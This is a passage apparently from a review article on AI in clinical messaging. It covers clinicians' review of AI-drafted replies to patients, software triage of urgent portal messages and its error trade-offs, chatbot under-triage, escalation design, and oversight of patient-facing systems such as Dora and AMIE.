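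This is good evidence that drafts can help with routine questions, but the questions were not about particular patients and most of the drafts were correct. Sharma's team measured the quality of all the answers, while Biro's team measured what happens when a draft is wrong. Both results could hold in the same clinic, because drafts could improve the average reply while making physicians less likely to recognise the rare emergency that a draft has missed.

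Breast screening may already be an example. According to Sánchez, in a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, readers detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with software support and 5.0 without it. That is a clear benefit overall, even if readers do worse on the cancers the software misses.

The Indian surgeons' comments suggest why drafts might have this mixed effect. One said that when writing from scratch she always wondered, "Am I forgetting something?" When editing, the surgeons mostly looked for things to remove, making 39 deletions and 14 additions. One would have told his patient to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong".

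A stronger version of Biro's experiment would randomly give physicians the same message with a faulty draft, a correct draft or no draft. Comparing faulty drafts with no draft would show how many emergencies physicians miss because of a faulty draft, and comparing correct drafts with no draft would show how many a correct draft helps them catch.

### What review costs

The time a draft saves depends on how much the clinician changes. The Indian surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds when they had a draft. They edited only 24% of the drafts, and those took an average of 50 seconds each, so almost all the time saved came from drafts they sent unchanged. Based on the averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft, which is enough to read the question and a 60-word draft once.

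Speed and safety conflict when clinicians review automated drafts before sending them. Seegmiller and colleagues describe how drafting can fail when clinicians have to rewrite poor drafts, which adds work, or when they send poor text to patients. A hospital that judges a tool by minutes saved will reward sending poor text over rewriting it, because rewriting takes longer.

Studies of live use have found mixed effects on speed. Researchers at Columbia University's medical center in New York studied Epic's drafting tool there and published their results in late 2026. Patients received replies 29.5% faster when clinicians used a draft, according to TechTarget. But overall response times rose by 8.6% after the tool was introduced. The tool did not meaningfully reduce after-hours work, and after-hours work increased for messages that arrived outside clinic hours.

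The first two results are compatible. Clinicians probably use drafts mainly for simple messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway, so the 29.5% may exaggerate the benefit. For other messages, they have to read a draft and then write their own reply. The study was retrospective, as Overton (2026) notes in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, so other changes at the hospital could also explain part of the 8.6%. The researchers advised caution about the after-hours findings because the data were weak. Faster replies also don't necessarily mean less work, since a clinician may just have opened the message earlier.

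Staff at another large health system in New York City used only 19.4% of the AI drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025). The study analysed the electronic record's logs for 75 staff members from October 2023 to August 2024. Better prompts raised the share of drafts used from 12% to 20%. Response times fell by about 7%, or about 20 seconds per message according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. However, staff needed slightly more steps to handle each message.

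The tool also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. Many of these may have been simple thanks or confirmations. A clinician who sees a useless draft on most messages has good reason to stop reading drafts carefully, including the few that matter.

Older pilots had similar results. In Stanford's 2023 pilot, clinicians used an average of 20% of drafts and spent as long reading and writing as before, according to Physician's Weekly. Yet their average perceived workload score fell from 61 to 47. Hu and colleagues report that San Diego physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. Drafting may make the work feel easier without making it faster. That benefits tired clinicians, but the ease could also be a sign that they are thinking less about each message.

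*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of what physicians change and how long it takes. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time in total. For example, if three replies in 100 need a four-minute clinical correction and 40 need a 30-second scheduling correction, the clinical corrections take 12 minutes and the scheduling ones take 20.

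Edits to scheduling details and edits to clinical interpretation call for different solutions. A drafting tool with access to the clinic's calendar could avoid many scheduling mistakes, giving physicians more time for clinical interpretation. If the tool keeps making these mistakes, physicians may come to think of review as correcting dates and stop looking for more serious errors.

### Ways to strengthen review

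Shortening drafts is the easiest change to make. In Mandal's study, physicians were more likely to use short drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. According to Dartmouth, physicians who work with its team estimate that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. One of the Indian surgeons called the longer drafts "a maze of information", and Sharma and colleagues suggest two sentences by default, with more detail on request. These findings concern preference and speed, not whether clinicians catch more errors. Shortening a draft could also remove the sentence that tells the patient when to seek help.

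Hospitals could also draft replies only for suitable messages. Mandal's team recommends this in NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, because constant drafts create clutter. Skipping messages that need no reply would remove much of this clutter at little risk. Deciding which of the others are suitable is harder. In the Spanish experiment, the assistant improved physicians' accuracy by 44 percentage points on the hardest quarter of cases and reduced it by 8 on the easiest. This suggests that hospitals should not follow the obvious rule of drafting replies to easy messages and leaving hard ones to physicians.

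That pattern arises partly because the researchers defined hard cases as those that unassisted physicians often got wrong, which left more room for improvement in those cases and almost none in the easy ones. They treat the result as exploratory, but it suggests that easy cases are not automatically safe, since a wrong suggestion can lead a physician to a wrong answer in a case they would have got right alone.

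Another proposal is to highlight the source of each statement, as MedAgentBrief's citations do. This should make wrong facts easier to catch, but it would not have helped with the child's ketoacidosis. For errors like that, it might be more useful to highlight the parts of the patient's message that the draft does not address, such as a mention of unusual thirst.

A related approach, having the software explain its reasoning, has had disappointing results in tests. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and showing the model's reasoning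 did not restore it. These results don't rule out a benefit from links to the chart, because a link gives the clinician an independent source to check, while an explanation is more output from the same model.

Forced checks make it harder to send a draft without reading it. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* describes a proposal for record systems to block any draft that a clinician hasn't reviewed. But software can detect only that someone opened the draft or clicked a box. The physicians in Biro's simulation would have passed such a check, since their task was to review the drafts.

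A better forced check would make the clinician think about the patient before the draft appears. For example, the clinician could read the message and rate its urgency as "today", "this week" or "routine" before seeing the draft. Someone who had already chosen "today" for a vomiting child would be less likely to accept a reply about stomach bugs. Sánchez similarly recommends that doctors form their own view before consulting the software, but presents this as a hypothesis. The check would take a few seconds per message, and clinicians might soon click "routine" out of habit.

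Sharma and colleagues suggest that clinicians should have to justify their edits. This could backfire, because it adds work for clinicians who correct a draft but not for those who send it unchanged. Asking for a reason when a clinician sends an unedited reply to a message with possible warning signs would direct that extra work to the riskier cases.

Training alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on artificial intelligence. Half received language model suggestions that contained serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course did not prevent this effect, and the trial could not show whether it reduced it because there was no untrained group.

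Hospitals could also occasionally plant a draft with a known error to see whether the clinician catches it. The software would have to stop the planted draft from reaching the patient, then tell the clinician about the error and let her write the real reply. This would measure d under ordinary working conditions, and it might keep clinicians alert because they would know that any draft could be a test. Some clinicians would resent it, and every planted draft would take time away from a patient.

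To show with 95% confidence that its clinicians catch at least 95% of harmful drafts, a hospital would need to plant harmful errors in 59 drafts and have the clinicians catch every one. The errors would have to include omissions and missed emergencies as well as wrong doses.

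## Rare emergencies and how they are escalated or missed

A clinician can correct a dangerous draft only if she opens the message in time. A portal inbox may contain hundreds of refill requests and questions about test results, along with one message from a patient who needs an ambulance. Software can scan messages as they arrive and alert someone to those that can't wait.

### How software picks out urgent messages

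The simplest way to detect emergencies in patient messages is to search for keywords, such as "chest pain" or "can't breathe". It may flag "no chest pain since the operation" and miss "it feels like someone is sitting on me".

A classifier learns from messages that clinicians have already labelled. One common type, logistic regression, gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. If the clinic sets the alert threshold at 0.3, a message that scores 0.35 triggers an alert to a nurse, while one that scores 0.25 waits in the ordinary queue.

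A language model can also judge urgency from written instructions, sometimes with a few examples, and may recognise a description of chest pain that doesn't use the word "chest". Speed and cost are not much of an obstacle. Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, describe a test system at Johns Hopkins in which GPT-4.1 performs four tasks on each message, including flagging critical ones. This takes about five seconds and costs at most 4.4 US cents per message. They did not measure how accurate the flags were, and the system has no confidence threshold. Many language model tools return only "urgent" or "not urgent", so a clinic that wants fewer misses has to rewrite the instructions rather than lower a threshold.

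Another approach is to rank messages. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, point out that clinicians in different specialties and places disagree about what counts as urgent, and that a label doesn't show which of ten urgent messages to open first. In their software, a model compares two messages at a time, along with each patient's diagnoses and medications where available, and judges which patient needs attention sooner. Once the model has compared every pair, the software sorts the inbox by how often each message came first. An inbox of 100 messages requires 4,950 comparisons, although the software can reuse old results when a new message arrives. Training small models for this task raised their inbox-sorting scores by 15 or 16 points.

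The researchers inferred most of the urgency labels from experts' replies, placing a message in the most urgent of six levels if, for example, the reply sent the patient to the emergency department. A model trained on these labels may therefore repeat clinicians' misjudgements. Ranking messages helps only while someone is reading the inbox, so at night the clinic still needs a threshold for deciding when to wake somebody.

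### How many urgent messages the software finds

Two recent studies of real messages had very different results. The more encouraging one, *Large language model-based triage of Hematology/Oncology patient messages* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), comes from a blood cancer clinic at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, where a language model adds an urgency label to each message in the clinician's inbox. The study reports a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 84.5%.

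The conference abstract doesn't give the size of the test, but its figures exactly fit a set of 100 messages in which the model caught 41 of 42 urgent ones and wrongly flagged 9 of the 58 others. Urgent messages are much rarer in the clinic's inbox, making up 433 of 10,683 (4%) according to the abstract. At that rate, a model with the same accuracy would catch about 423 urgent messages and raise about 1,590 false alarms, so only about one alert in five would be for an urgent message.

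*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 2,000 messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians independently labelled each message and found hazards in 165 (8.2%). The table shows some of the results. XGBoost is a classifier that combines many small decision trees.

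| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 1,000 messages | Hazards missed per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and pattern rules | 6% | 98% | 21 | 78 |
| Logistic regression | 97% | 9% | 913 | 3 |
| XGBoost | 42% | 72% | 289 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 87% | 143 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 86% | 153 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 99% | 7 | 81 |

The logistic regression missed very few hazards, but only because it flagged 91% of all messages. The language models missed more than two-thirds of the hazards, despite instructions to err towards escalation. The researchers required at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity before software could sort messages without a physician. No method met both requirements at any threshold, and neither did any of the 217 voting schemes or 156 two-stage combinations they tried.

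The language models did much better on 41 scenarios written by physicians, where GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the hazards and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81%. When the researchers also gave each model eight similar messages with their correct labels, both models caught every hazard in the scenarios. On the real messages, the same change reduced GPT-5.5's sensitivity from 32% to 26% and Claude's from 30% to 22%. A hospital that tested only the scenarios could have adopted a change that made the tool miss more hazards in its patients' messages.

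Basu's team suggests that language explains much of the gap. The real messages used simpler English, and 59% contained colloquial expressions, compared with 20% of the scripted ones. The physicians agreed closely about which real messages were hazardous (kappa 0.82), so the messages probably contained signs that a trained reader could recognise.

These figures may not apply to every clinic. "Hazard" covered problems such as worsening substance use as well as medical emergencies, so a sensitivity of 32% does not mean GPT-5.5 would miss two-thirds of heart attacks. The classifiers were trained on only 570 messages, and a larger set might have improved them. The paper's results table also seems to contain a mistake, because it lists a sensitivity of 2.4% for a system supposedly tuned to be highly sensitive. Still, the study is much larger than the Kaiser test appears to be, and it used messages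 with a realistic share of hazards.

### What moving the threshold does

Emergencies are rarer in a general inbox than hazards were in the Medicaid study, which excluded purely administrative messages. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages, of which 50 are emergencies, and its software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. The software catches 47 or 48 of the emergencies and misses two or three. It also flags 10% of the other 9,950 messages, producing 995 false alarms. Staff receive about 1,043 alerts, fewer than 5% of which are for actual emergencies.

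The table shows how these numbers might change if the clinic raised or lowered the threshold. The accuracy figures are illustrative.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 98% | 10 | 199 | 17% |
| Medium | 95% | 90% | 2 or 3 | 995 | 4.6% |
| Low | 99% | 70% | 0 or 1 | 2,985 | 1.6% |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold catches two more emergencies and adds 1,990 false alarms. At one minute each, a nurse would need about 33 hours to read the false alarms, or 17 hours for each extra emergency. Many people would consider this a good use of a nurse's time if it prevents a death, but the clinic needs enough staff to do it.

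Basu and colleagues found a much harsher trade-off with real software. Adjusting XGBoost's threshold to raise its sensitivity from 59% to 95% would increase alerts from about 420 to about 910 per 1,000 messages. Among settings with at least 85% sensitivity, the best was a logistic regression setting that flagged 729 messages in every 1,000 and still missed 12 hazards. The researchers consider this usable if clinicians review the flagged messages. But a clinic that urgently reviews nearly three-quarters of its messages might do almost as well by reading all of them promptly.

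False alarms also make people more likely to dismiss later alerts, an effect called alert fatigue. At the medium threshold, a nurse would see about 21 false alarms for every real one, and at the low threshold about 60. Suppose she recognises 95% of the real emergencies among her alerts at the medium threshold, but only 85% at the low threshold because she is reading faster. She would then act on about 45 of the 50 emergencies at the medium threshold and 42 at the low one. The low threshold would still look safer in a test of the software alone, because it flags more of the emergencies.

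A low threshold makes more sense when a clinic has people whose main job is to read messages. Kaiser's Southern California group designed another message-sorting tool to favour timely intervention over high scores on conventional measures, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*. The group also has a central hub where clinicians handle portal messages. Guo and colleagues cite a live trial in which automatic message routing reduced response times and the number of staff who handled each message.

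### Under-triage by chatbots

Software that misses an emergency is more dangerous when it advises patients directly. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that answers health questions and suggests how soon to see a clinician. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote 60 cases and submitted each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

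The widely reported result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 52% of responses (33 of 64). All 64 responses were to four cases that described just two conditions, worsening asthma and early diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. A separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta contained no under-triage, so the 52% is not an estimate for emergencies in general.

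The results suggest the tool recognises textbook emergencies but has trouble with patients who look fairly well but are getting worse. In one asthma response, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then treated it as reassuring that he could still speak in full sentences.

The format of the test may also have affected the result. The instructions required the tool to answer with a letter and not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergency cases to six other models. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 21% if the models had to answer with a letter and 50% if they could answer freely.

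The rise to 50% depends partly on scoring. Every free answer scored as under-triage recommended same-day care, which the scale grouped with "24 to 48 hours". Many of the free answers also told patients to go to the emergency department if they had some further sign, as a chatbot would in a longer conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that the original finding was wrong. The scoring still matters, because someone whose inhaler has stopped working needs treatment now and could wait until the afternoon for a same-day appointment.

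Other recent tests also found that under-triage varies by model and condition. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk breathing problems in 8% of its 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* reports that a system for patients recovering from surgery handled 12 of 14 life-threatening cases correctly. It missed a hot, swollen, painful leg, which suggests a blood clot, and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm. With only 14 cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 96%.

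Ramaswamy's team also found that reassuring details can change the response. In cases where physicians considered either of two neighbouring levels of urgency acceptable, adding a relative's reassurance raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3% to 13%. The effect was fairly mild, since almost all the changed recommendations were still acceptable and only about half of the changes were towards less urgent care.

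In a more troubling example, researchers tested ChatGPT Health with the case of a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis helpline banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide. A hospital that gives its triage software more of the chart should therefore check that normal results don't make the software less likely to raise an alert.

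### A Friday evening message

The following invented case shows how several small failures can combine. A 61-year-old woman had chemotherapy for breast cancer ten days ago. At 6:40 on Friday evening she writes to her family doctor's clinic: "Feeling a bit shivery, I think my grandson has given me his cold. Is it OK to take paracetamol?"

Chemotherapy can leave a patient with so few white blood cells that an infection becomes life-threatening within hours. Shivering may be the first sign, before she has a measurable fever. She needs to speak to someone immediately and may need antibiotics in hospital that evening.

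The first failure occurs because the keyword list includes "fever", "chills" and "temperature", but she has used none of them. A classifier may give "cold" and "paracetamol" low weights because they usually appear in harmless messages. Adding "shivery" to the list would catch this message but not one from a patient who writes that she "can't get warm". A stronger safeguard is a rule that sends a nurse any message in which a patient on chemotherapy reports a new symptom, however mildly the patient describes it.

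That rule works only if the software has a record of the chemotherapy. The cancer centre gave the drugs by drip and recorded them in its own system, so the clinic's medication list contains only a blood pressure tablet. The cancer centre could close this gap by sending the clinic a treatment flag with start and end dates. Privacy software can create a similar gap. In the Johns Hopkins test system, the step that removed patients' names sometimes removed the names of medications too. If the problem list mentions cancer but the available records don't show whether treatment is under way, the software should treat the answer as unknown and pass the message to a person.

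Knowing that a patient is on chemotherapy also makes alerts more reliable. Suppose one in ten symptom messages from these patients is an emergency. At the same 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, just over half of the alerts in this group would be real, compared with fewer than 5% in the general inbox. The clinic could therefore use a lower threshold for these patients without overwhelming its nurses.

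In this case the software files the message under medications, marks it as routine and drafts a reply: "Yes, paracetamol is fine for cold symptoms. Rest, drink plenty of fluids and let us know if you feel worse." The advice would suit most people with a cold, but paracetamol could lower this woman's temperature and hide the fever. The software could prevent this by checking for warning signs before it drafts a reply. If it can't rule out a dangerous cause, it should withhold the draft and ask a nurse to phone the patient.

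At 7:30 the nurse covering the clinic checks the inbox before going home. The screen shows each message's category and the start of the draft reply. She sees a medication question with a sensible reply ready to send and leaves it for Monday. She hasn't opened the message, so she hasn't seen the word "shivery". The physicians in Biro's simulation had to open each message, and they still missed most of the faulty drafts. If the nurse had been required to rate the urgency before the draft appeared, she would have read the patient's own words first.

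Nobody opens the queue on Saturday. The patient has had no reply, so she assumes her question wasn't urgent, takes paracetamol and goes to bed. That night her husband finds her confused and calls an ambulance. Even after everything else had failed, an automatic acknowledgement could have prevented this if it had told her that nobody would read her message before Monday, and that anyone having chemotherapy who feels shivery or unwell should ring a 24-hour number immediately.

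Even an "urgent" label might not have saved her. At the Kaiser clinic, "urgent" meant a clinician should review the message within 24 to 48 hours. If her clinic used the same standard, a nurse could open the message on Sunday evening and still be on time. A clinic with cancer patients needs a separate category for messages that require a response within minutes.

Multiplying the failure rates of these safeguards would understate the risk, because they can fail together, as a software check and the clinician review that follows it can. Here, the missing chemotherapy record affected the urgency rating, the draft and the nurse's impression of the draft. The treatment flag and the acknowledgement are valuable because they don't rely on the same faulty information.

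### Designing the escalation

Software should escalate messages it cannot classify confidently, as well as those it flags as emergencies. A clinic can do this by setting two thresholds. Messages above the upper one trigger an immediate alert, and those below the lower one join the ordinary queue. The software abstains on messages in between, leaving the decision to a nurse who reads them within, say, an hour.

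Basu and colleagues tried a version of this by counting how many of their 13 tools flagged each message. A quarter of the messages flagged by seven or more tools were real hazards. The plan was to take no action on messages flagged by one tool or none, but 10 of those 244 messages (4%) were also hazards. That is about half the rate in the whole set, so having so few flags was weak evidence that a message was harmless. The plan also left messages with two to six flags, 82% of the total, for clinicians to read. Abstaining is safe only if there are enough clinicians to make the decisions the software leaves to them.

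Each escalation needs a time limit that suits the danger. The limit should run from the moment the patient sends the message, because a software delay matters as much to her as a delay by a nurse. For the woman on chemotherapy, the clinic might allow ten minutes for someone to accept the alert and another ten for that person to phone her.

The alert also needs a named recipient. If it goes to a shared inbox with six members, each can reasonably assume another will deal with it. Escalation is a handover, and confusion about who is responsible is as dangerous as it is at a change of shift. The software should take the name from the current rota, including nights and holidays, and the clinic should check what happens when two people swap shifts.

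A system can show that an alert reached a phone even if nobody has read it. The recipient should therefore have to confirm receipt with an action, such as pressing "I am calling the patient now". In the I-PASS handover format, the person taking over restates the tasks for the same reason. Ideally, the recipient also records the outcome, because a nurse may accept an alert and be called away before she dials.

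Finally, the clinic has to decide what happens if nobody answers an alert, because leaving it open until someone notices is not a safe default. The system might alert a second person after 10 minutes and a hospital's on-call team after 20. If neither responds, it should message the patient to say that this might be an emergency and that they should go to the emergency department or call an ambulance.

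In the earlier example, staff received about 1,043 alerts. If nobody answered 5% of them, about 52 patients would be told under this default to seek emergency care, and roughly 50 of them wouldn't need it. The unnecessary visits would cause worry and expense and add to crowding in emergency departments. The best way to limit them is to answer more of the alerts.

A clinic can test the whole escalation chain by sending a dummy emergency at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long a person takes to respond. This would reveal an outdated rota or a silenced phone, which testing the software's accuracy could not detect.

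### What a record without harm can prove

The triage studies above do not document any patients harmed because software missed an emergency. They couldn't have, because they compared the software's ratings of written cases or stored messages with physicians' judgements. A clinic that uses such a tool may also have no known cases of harm, and it needs to know how much that should reassure it.

Suppose harm occurs in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

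(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives the rule of three, that the upper 95% confidence limit for the rate is about 3/n when no events occur in n cases. The same calculation gives the 59 planted drafts needed to show that clinicians catch at least 95% of harmful ones, which the rule approximates as 3/0.05, or 60.

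In Stanford's ward trial, physicians rated 100 draft summaries and saw no potential for severe harm in any of them. That result is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, or 300 in 10,000. To show that the rate of severe harm is below 1 in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases in a row without any. A single case of severe harm would raise the requirement to about 47,000.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE, a conversational system from Google, before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation live and had instructions to interrupt if, for example, the patient seemed likely to come to harm. No physician had to interrupt, but with only 100 patients, the rule of three means the true rate of interruptions in similar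 patients could be as high as 3%. The study provides even less evidence about emergencies, because clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care.

How precisely a clinic can estimate its software's miss rate for emergencies depends on how many emergencies the software has faced, not how many messages. If the software processes 10,000 messages, including 50 emergencies, and misses none, the clinic can conclude only that the miss rate is probably below 6%. To show that it is below 1%, the software would have to catch 300 emergencies in a row, which would take 60,000 messages at the same rate of emergencies.

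The rule holds only if someone would notice any harm, the cases resemble future ones, and the system stays the same. After an update to the model or a change in the patients, earlier cases count for less. Missed emergencies are also hard to find. In the example with 10,000 messages, the software leaves about 8,960 unflagged, including two or three emergencies, so a nurse checking them at random would have to read about 3,600 to find one. A more efficient check is to list the patients who died or went to hospital within a few days of sending a message, then look at how the software rated their messages and who opened them.

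## Systems that talk to patients without prior review of each reply

When a system replies to patients by itself, the patient hears or reads any mistake before a clinician can correct it. Clinicians can still oversee the system by limiting it to a narrow task and taking over the difficult cases, watching its conversations live, keeping the medical decisions for themselves, or reviewing its replies afterwards. These arrangements catch different mistakes and take very different amounts of clinicians' time.

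### Dora: a narrow task with escalation

The British company Ufonia makes Dora, a system that telephones patients after cataract surgery. Dora asks about symptoms and works out whether the patient needs to see a clinician.

Dora's published trial is out of date because the calls took place in 2021–22, before Dora used large language models. The trial, reported in *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert et al., 2024), recruited 225 patients at two UK teaching hospitals. An early version, Dora R1, phoned them about three weeks after their operations. An ophthalmologist listened to each call and independently judged whether any of five symptoms was significant and whether the patient needed further review.

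The analysis covered 202 patients. Dora had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%, with the ophthalmologist's decision treated as correct. It completed 195 of the 202 calls (96.5%) without help. The researchers estimated that it saved £35.18 in staff costs per patient.

Dora would have discharged four patients whom the ophthalmologist would not have. Clinicians called them back, and none needed further review. This is only mildly reassuring, because even if half of such patients needed review, there would be a one in 16 chance that none of the four did.

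Of the 117 patients whom Dora would have discharged, another 11 (9%) later had an unexpected change in their care. The ophthalmologist had also recommended discharging all 11. The 94% therefore measures how often Dora agreed with an expert who heard the same call and, like Dora, could not examine the eye. A human caller would probably have missed the same patients, so these cases reflect a weakness of telephone follow-up in general.

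Dora's narrow task makes it easier to oversee. The hospital knows which operation each patient had, and its specialists can list the symptoms that matter after that operation. But a patient can mention something that isn't on the list, such as chest pain, so Dora also needs a rule that passes anything unexpected to a person.

### Simulated patients and staged release

A newer version of Dora uses language models. The available account of it is a talk by one of the company's engineers, *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (Joselowitz, 2026). Joselowitz reports about 200,000 clinical calls across 20 UK hospitals and says two clinics in the United States already use Dora. He gives no figures for patient outcomes.

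In his demonstration, Dora tells a patient that blurred vision should improve quickly over the first few days and that they should avoid swimming for a month. No clinician approves these answers before the patient receives them. A language model can invent such advice, so R1's results are not evidence that the newer version is safe.

Ufonia first tests each new version of Dora on simulated patients, using a system called MATRIX. A language model plays the patient and follows a scenario, for example by asking whether Dora is human. Another model checks the conversation against a list of expected behaviours and hazards that clinicians helped to write. The hazards include missing a sudden loss of vision, inventing a medical answer and ignoring a patient's distress. If the second model finds a hazard, it marks the conversation as failed and gives the reason.

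Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations thousands of times without putting a patient at risk. It can also show how Dora responds to a rare complication, whereas a hospital relying on ordinary monitoring might wait years to see enough patients to find out.

The method depends on how realistic the simulated patients are and how accurately the model checks the conversations. To test realism, Ufonia showed people real consultations alongside simulated ones. In three of four sets, most people thought the simulated patient was more realistic. This shows that the conversations are convincing, but they may still leave out the odd or indirect ways real patients describe an emergency. Such gaps would matter because Basu's team found that language models did much worse on real messages than on scripted ones.

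Joselowitz reports that the checking model had a sensitivity of 0.999 and an F1 score of 0.96 in Ufonia's own test, which used 240 artificial conversations, 160 of them with a deliberate hazard. A single miss among the 160 would reduce sensitivity to 0.994, so the 0.999 is presumably an average over repeated runs. Deliberate hazards may be easier to find than accidental ones.

Ufonia uses the test results to improve Dora's instructions. A program tries different wordings and keeps those that score best. Missing a warning sign carries a larger penalty than asking an unnecessary question. Setting the size of the penalty is a clinical decision, like choosing an alert threshold.

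A version that passes the simulations goes through three more stages. People first try it out, then clinicians supervise its calls with real patients, and finally it works more independently while staff monitor it. Joselowitz says that each stage must provide enough evidence to justify the next.

Speech adds its own hazards. In one example, Dora is partway through telling a patient to avoid bright lights and something else when the patient interrupts with a question. A weaker model may answer the question and never finish the warning. Checking only for false statements would not catch this omission.

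### AMIE: live supervision

Brodeur and colleagues tested Google's AMIE under live supervision at a Boston primary care clinic from April to November 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 models. Each patient typed answers to its questions up to five days before their appointment. AMIE then summarised the answers, let the patient correct the summary, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary.

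The supervising physician watched through a shared screen and had to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

- The patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else.
- The conversation with AMIE was causing the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

The supervisor also spoke to the patient afterwards to answer questions and correct any mistakes. The researchers tried this with ten patients first, then paused to check that the supervision was working.

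Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they spoke up in three. One asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, and there was none. Another explained when a patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that a patient's operation was still to come, when it had already happened. Counting only stops therefore misses some of what the supervisors contributed. Two of the three remarks concerned urgency, which drafting tools also tend to misjudge.

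The study also shows that it can be hard to keep unsuitable patients away from an automated system. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Even so, two such patients started a conversation, because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. Dora is less prone to this problem because hospital records reliably show who has had cataract surgery.

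AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of patients, but the first suggestion matched it for only 56%. Patients therefore often saw a wrong diagnosis at the top of the list, although AMIE presented its suggestions as tentative. The appointment was meant to let a clinician correct any misunderstanding, but in 16 of 60 survey responses (27%), the clinician had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand.

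Live supervision lets a physician correct an error while the patient is still there. But the supervisor sees each reply at the same time as the patient, so the patient may read a dangerous sentence before the supervisor can react. Live supervision also occupies a physician for the whole conversation, which is reasonable in a trial of 100 patients, but a clinic that did it permanently would save little or no physician time.

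### Guardrailed AMIE: leaving the decision to a physician

A system can save more of a physician's time by asking all the questions and leaving the advice to the physician, who can give it later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrailed AMIE, a version of AMIE that works this way. It must not give patients a diagnosis or any advice tailored to them, such as which treatment or tests to have.

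One model asks the patient questions, and no person reviews its replies before they are sent. A second model checks each reply for individual advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times. The system then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. A physician must approve this message before the patient receives it. The physician reads the note and message alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

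The researchers tested it with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, the same actors also consulted a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of early-career physicians, all of whom had to follow the same rules. More experienced physicians reviewed the notes and draft messages without knowing who or what had written them.

| Measure | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
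|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations with no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Messages that the reviewing physician accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Correct first diagnosis (automatic scoring) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
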